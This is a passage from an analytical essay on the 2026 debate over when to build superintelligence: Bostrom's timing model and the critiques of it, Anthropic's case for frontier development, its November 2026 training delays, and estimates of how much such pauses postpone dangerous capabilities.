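A fixed pause also can't be adjusted to what people learn along the way. In another version of the model, developers don't know how dangerous their system is and test it repeatedly, launching sooner if it passes and later if it fails. In one scenario, testing lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5% and lengthens the average wait by a year and a half. In another, it shortens the average wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. Bostrom warns that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

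He also lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, development could move to less careful countries, a temporary pause could turn into a permanent ban, or some progress could continue during the pause and create an overhang. Most of these are arguments of the kind that "good things are good" is supposed to answer. Bostrom calls the dangers plausible but doesn't estimate any of them. A commenter replied that several describe a pause failing rather than a working pause causing harm. People who want strong evidence before they count the second-order harms of AI research should want it for these harms too.

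### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom reached nearly the opposite conclusion in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". The argument about spreading through space that Barnett rejected for AI comes from this paper. Because the stars will last for billions of years, a delay loses only a tiny share of the possible lives, so Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. In the 2026 model, with a risk of 20%, the same reduction is worth a delay of about six months. Bostrom could accept both results because the first comes from an impersonal view and the second from a person-affecting one.

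On an impersonal view, what matters is whether humanity survives, not whether people alive today live to see the benefits. The main drawback of waiting is therefore the chance that something else, such as a war or a pandemic, destroys humanity first. Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year, a figure invented for illustration. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls at a continuous 10% a year, then under the timing rule waiting is worthwhile for 30 years, until the risk has fallen to about 1%.

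In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Oliver Habryka compared this person-affecting view to that of someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't mind killing others to avoid it. He thought earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that real political decisions rest on an even narrower basis, since voters care little about people in future millennia or even about foreigners alive today. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether humanity goes extinct.

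Habryka is right about that difference, but the comparison with a killer is unfair. As another commenter said, some very altruistic people hold person-affecting views because they doubt that creating happy people helps anyone. They needn't be selfish, since they can give a stranger's life as much weight as their own.

Jan Kulveit's objection is harder to answer, because it applies even if only existing people count. He said that besides a long and pleasant life, people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He thought that AI could help people understand the world better than they do now. He said that the wish for the world not to end belonged in the analysis he had set aside. But many people alive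 today want humanity to continue, so a model of their interests that leaves this out is incomplete.

Even a small concern for future generations changes the best launch date a lot. One commenter reran Bostrom's model for people who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for that concern. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, a selfish person would wait eight months and have a life expectancy of 1,120 years. The people in the commenter's version would wait eleven years and have a life expectancy of 1,008 years. The extra wait would reduce the risk of extinction at launch from about 19% to 6%. In every case in Bostrom's table, they would wait at least four years.

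### Consent

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his own views about AI, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He finds this shockingly elitist. A surgeon who is sure that an operation would help still has to ask the patient. Häggström accepts that asking everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and instead wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

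Häggström also doubts that most people would take the gamble. He expects that if someone offered them a thousand years of life in return for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, they would think that person was on drugs. One could reply that they misjudge their own interests, but he considers that reply paternalistic, and he doesn't favour paternalism that risks killing everyone.

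Kulveit had raised a similar point, that the surgery analogy has a planner decide for the patient. Bostrom answered that patients presumably decide for themselves, and that working out the risks can inform their choice. He added that whatever process decides the matter for AI will probably not be morally ideal or fully legitimate, so it is useful to know which direction people should push in.

This defends the calculation but doesn't show that anyone may act on it. A company that launches at a 19% risk imposes that risk on billions of people who never agreed to it, including those who would rather live an ordinary life. A delay also affects people who didn't agree to it. An 85-year-old with cancer might gladly accept the risk, and a majority vote to wait could take away that person's only chance of a cure. But most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them, and Bostrom's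 calculation counts the two equally. Anyone who shares that common view should demand a lower risk than the calculation allows, even if a majority favours launching.

### Uncertain inputs and the risk of misuse

The two most important inputs, the current risk and the speed of safety progress, are guesses. If the current risk is 50%, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends launching at once if safety improves by 1% a year, and waiting 9.4 years if it improves by 10%. Nobody can measure safety progress well enough to tell 1% from 10%. Bostrom advised readers to look at the general patterns rather than dwell on the specific numbers.

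Another commenter complained that Bostrom models safety progress in detail but never estimates the chance that medicine will extend life without superintelligence. He does calculate that, with AGI available today and an 80% risk, the best pause would lengthen from 6.3 years to 18 if death rates fell to 1 in 1,400 once AGI existed. In the comments, he agreed that progress in medicine or in freezing people for later revival would justify a longer wait, but said that work on ageing has been slow and that few people choose to be frozen.

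The model also includes no outcome worse than death. One reader thought an AI that obeys a few powerful people could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. That risk would count against an early launch even for someone who cares only about people alive today.

Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Kulveit expected people to quote it as a case for acceleration anyway, and to fall back on its careful assumptions when challenged. Bostrom called this plausible and said he has no particular talent for staying on message. The Marginal Revolution post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) introduced the paper to a wide audience by quoting its abstract, which mentions the person-affecting view but not the warning about policy. The slogan about harbours is much easier to remember than the view or the warning.

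Häggström doesn't think such disclaimers are enough, because Bostrom chose to publish this analysis first and postpone the one that counts future generations. Häggström has nightmares about policymakers getting hold of the paper. He worries most that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, will treat it as a reason to go faster.

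## Anthropic: building frontier models and delaying one

Since Häggström voiced that fear, Dario Amodei has slowed down slightly. In November 2026, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. He also explained why the company builds frontier models, the most capable that exist, even though he thinks AI carries serious risks. His explanation relies heavily on how other people respond to Anthropic, so it is a good test of whether defenders of AI work count second-order effects fairly.

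### Three reasons to build

Amodei started his career as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he expected it to become the best way to speed up medical research. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he says AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Anthropic also argues that safety research needs strong models. In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, the company said the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers without such systems couldn't study them. Amodei adds that carefully built AI is likely to be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse.

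The third reason is influence on rivals and governments, which Amodei calls the Race to the Top. Many people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026), a critic, partly agrees, granting that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

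The case for Anthropic depends mostly on its influence, because other companies could supply much of the other benefit. If Anthropic closed, scientists would presumably get similar help from OpenAI's or Google's models, perhaps slightly later. Anthropic therefore adds much less to medicine than the total value of the cures its models help produce.

### Influence in both directions

Influence on rivals is a second-order effect that works only if recruits pass on the message and managers act on it. Anyone who counts it in Anthropic's favour must also count the other ways rivals respond to a strong competitor, such as spending more and launching sooner, which shorten the timeline.

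Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field", though he says the Race to the Top works better for the leading company. He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy despite many mistakes, and says the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. But he doesn't quantify the strategy's benefit or the acceleration there, so readers can't tell which he thinks is larger, or by how much.

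Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the trade is a bad one. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that even the best current practices are woefully inadequate. It also notes Amodei's remark that a company can still push others towards better practices, though less powerfully, when it isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic should weigh only the extra influence it gains by leading against the extra acceleration.

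A recent exchange suggests that good practices can also spread to Anthropic from other companies. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal measurements of his company's progress, which labs rarely share. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's own measurements (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

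A commenter on LessWrong put the defence of Anthropic into numbers. Suppose that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. The commenter concluded that stopping alone would be a bad bet. This would be right if Anthropic's model replaced the rival's. But both companies will keep building, and either could cause a catastrophe. A fuller version is

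chance that things go well = a × [d + (1 − d) × b]

where a is the chance that the careful company's AI is safe, b is the chance that the rival's is, and d is the chance that a safe AI from the careful company would protect everyone from an unsafe one. If the careful company stays out, the chance is just 60%. The table shows how large d must be for the company to improve on that. The changes of five points are invented.

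| Effect of the careful company on the race | a | b | Chance of protection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% | 38% |
| Rival copies its safety practices | 80% | 65% | 29% |
| Competition makes both hurry | 75% | 55% | 56% |
| Both effects | 75% | 60% | 50% |

Someone who counts only the good influence would think a 29% chance of protection is enough, but the company needs 50%. The formula assumes the two companies fail independently. If the careful company's AI failed only when the rival's would have failed too, any chance of protection would justify taking part.

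### Whether a careful company may take the risk

Häggström's complaints about Amodei began with Amodei's essay from earlier in 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei was sceptical of the theory that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power. He said that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat arguments about them turn out to be wrong. Häggström replied that if work in the lab has shown Amodei why the theory fails, he owes everyone an explanation. This is a fair request. If AI behaviour is as hard to predict as Amodei says, that is a reason to doubt confident predictions of safety as well as of doom.

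Amodei answered in November that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing and whether they will hold it back. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, disagrees. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would require many years of slower development. The United States doesn't have that long a lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to agree to slow down.

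Other critics object to the reasoning even if Anthropic is the safest developer. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responds to a plan Scott Alexander had defended, in which the most safety-minded companies build up a lead and use it for safety work at the last moment. Buterin objects that this amounts to saying "we are the good guys, and so we should accelerate". Any company can say that. If four companies each speed up because they believe they are the most careful, at least three of them are doing so on a false belief.

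Alexander replied that he would prefer a pause by everyone, including governments, and that his second choice would be a pause among the most safety-minded companies (Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). Amodei denies that the Race to the Top means building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Yet one of his reasons for not stopping is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so his case depends partly on who wins.

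In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares argues that a company that builds a dangerous technology because it would do so more safely than others must also do everything it can to change the circumstances that seem to force it to race. Soares doesn't claim to know whether building the technology for that reason is moral. Eleven days later, Amodei proposed a law that would make all frontier companies assess their risks, submit to testing, admit outside evaluators and slow down. The proposal partly does what Soares wanted, though Anthropic gives up much less by proposing a law than it would by stopping.

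### The decisions of November 2026

Amodei announced three measures that Anthropic was taking by itself:

1. It delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security that protects it from theft, and that no incident had prompted the delay.
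2. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
3. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another thought that somebody inside the company would expose a fake pause. Outsiders can't tell whether the pause delayed anything because they don't know when the run would otherwise have started. The evaluators who have roughly the same access as Anthropic's employees might be able to find out.

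Häggström was less impressed by the 14-day wait. In September he had compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 50. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) changes the 50 to 85. Amodei wants a law requiring waits of 60 to 90 days, but won't adopt them unless his competitors do too. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it.

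### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

The AI Futures Project estimated that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate comes from a model of a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better systems that speed it up further. The model's inputs are uncertain, so its results vary widely.

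The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research continues. That explains most of the shrinkage:

1. For six weeks, researchers keep improving their training methods with the help of existing models.
2. The January run uses those improvements, so it produces a better model than the November run would have.
3. The main loss is that the new model starts helping with research six weeks later.

A rough version, much simpler than the group's own model, is

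delay in dangerous capabilities = delay in training × extra research speed from the new model

If a six-week delay postpones danger by two to three days, the new model would have made research about 5% to 7% faster. If it would have made research 50% faster, the same delay would postpone danger by three weeks. A training delay therefore postpones danger for longer once AI systems do most of the research.

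Kaplan's account of Anthropic's progress fits the small estimate. He writes that better algorithms have contributed most to the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is fewer than outsiders usually assume. If progress had come mainly from larger training runs, delaying one would have interrupted it much more. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so the delay could even speed up some of Anthropic's research if the company uses the idle chips for experiments.

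Companies can also improve models without new pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning. Pachocki has suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on how well their models predict text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support such limits but consider them weaker than other measures, partly because companies could game them. Kaplan warns that the limits would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

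The shorter 14-day wait has a larger effect because it would apply to every new model, including later ones that contribute much more to research. The next table combines Lifland's results with those from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the same group's model.

| Wait before each new model helps with research | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work | Delay until superintelligence |
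|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Lifland calls it generous to assume that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Amodei proposed it only for significantly more capable models. Häggström had estimated that 14-day waits would add 84 days, assuming six more generations of models and no progress during the waits. In the simulation, they add less than half of that, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that these waits wouldn't add that much time.

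### If one company speeds up instead

By the same reasoning, a company that starts one training run six weeks early would bring danger forward by two or three days. Paul Christiano guessed that his early work on RLHF and language models had about the same effect. The shift is small compared with the whole timeline, but at the invented rate of 219,000 expected deaths per lost day, it would mean about 440,000 to 660,000 expected deaths.

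It would be inconsistent to dismiss Anthropic's delay as worthless but call an equally small acceleration a catastrophe, or to praise the delay for slowing the race but treat Anthropic's years of competition as harmless. But the estimate covers only one training run. A better training method speeds up research, which the delay didn't affect, and rivals may copy the method.

The rough calculation also leaves out how rivals react to a product. Oliver Habryka's figure for ChatGPT was much larger, eight to sixteen weeks, mainly because he counted the investment and competition that followed. Nobody in these exchanges has made a comparable estimate for Anthropic's models. Without one, "two or three days" is a poor defence of the company as a whole, though it may be a good one for an engineer who helps with one training run.

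The estimate also shows why a company has little incentive to slow down. Anthropic may lose six weeks to its rivals, while everyone else gains two or three days, a ratio of about 17 to 1. Conversely, a company that speeds up by six weeks gains six weeks on its competitors and spreads the harm of the lost days over the whole world.

### When one company's delay is worth its cost

Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whose move to Anthropic had troubled Wei Dai, examines this question in an essay on restraint, writing only for himself. He starts with an ideal case where everyone slows down together. Like Bostrom, he weighs the safety gained against the deaths during the wait, and he adds a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. He calculates that a year's delay must lower the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage points to be worthwhile. The lower figure applies to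 people who care mostly about humanity's survival. He thinks safety research could easily achieve this for at least a few years.

A single company faces a harder choice. Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead" (slowing down without falling behind) from "dropping out of the race". CA23 predicts that Anthropic's lead will be under a month when it matters. If its lead is that small now, a six-week delay would use it up, unless rivals slowed down too. One commenter believed that OpenAI had recently lost about as much time to its own safety problems.

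A company that drops out can put more of its resources into safety research that anyone can use, but the others go on creating the danger it wanted to avoid. Weaker competitors also catch up with it. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match the leader's performance a little over two years after the leader stopped.

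The result depends largely on whether others follow. In Carlsmith's example of two competing countries, the risk of extinction is 50% if yours builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing lowers the risk by ten points if the other country is rushing anyway, but raises it by forty if it isn't. Suppose your restraint has a chance q of persuading the other side to hold back too. The risk is then

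60% − 50% × q

which is below 50% once q exceeds 20%. Carlsmith warns that some competitors don't believe in the danger and will rush whatever anyone else does. For them, q is close to zero.

A company can pause without betting everything on q. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one leading lab stop its capabilities research, move those staff to alignment and products, and resume if the others don't follow. If the attempt fails, the lab loses only the time it spent waiting. But it is hard to decide when the attempt has failed, since rivals may respond slowly or only in part.

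Anthropic's delay could also be worthwhile even if nobody follows. The two or three days measure only the effect on the timeline. If the company uses the six weeks to protect the next model from theft or correct a flaw in its alignment, that would directly improve safety, which may be worth far more than those few days. Outsiders can check later whether security and alignment improved, which is easier than working out how rivals would otherwise have behaved.

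Many employees of frontier AI companies want outside help with larger delays. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing everyone down. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about rules within one country, because a government can hold competing companies to the same standard without making them share their secrets. He sees no equally neutral authority over rival countries, and he worries that trying to create one could concentrate power or lose ground to authoritarian states.
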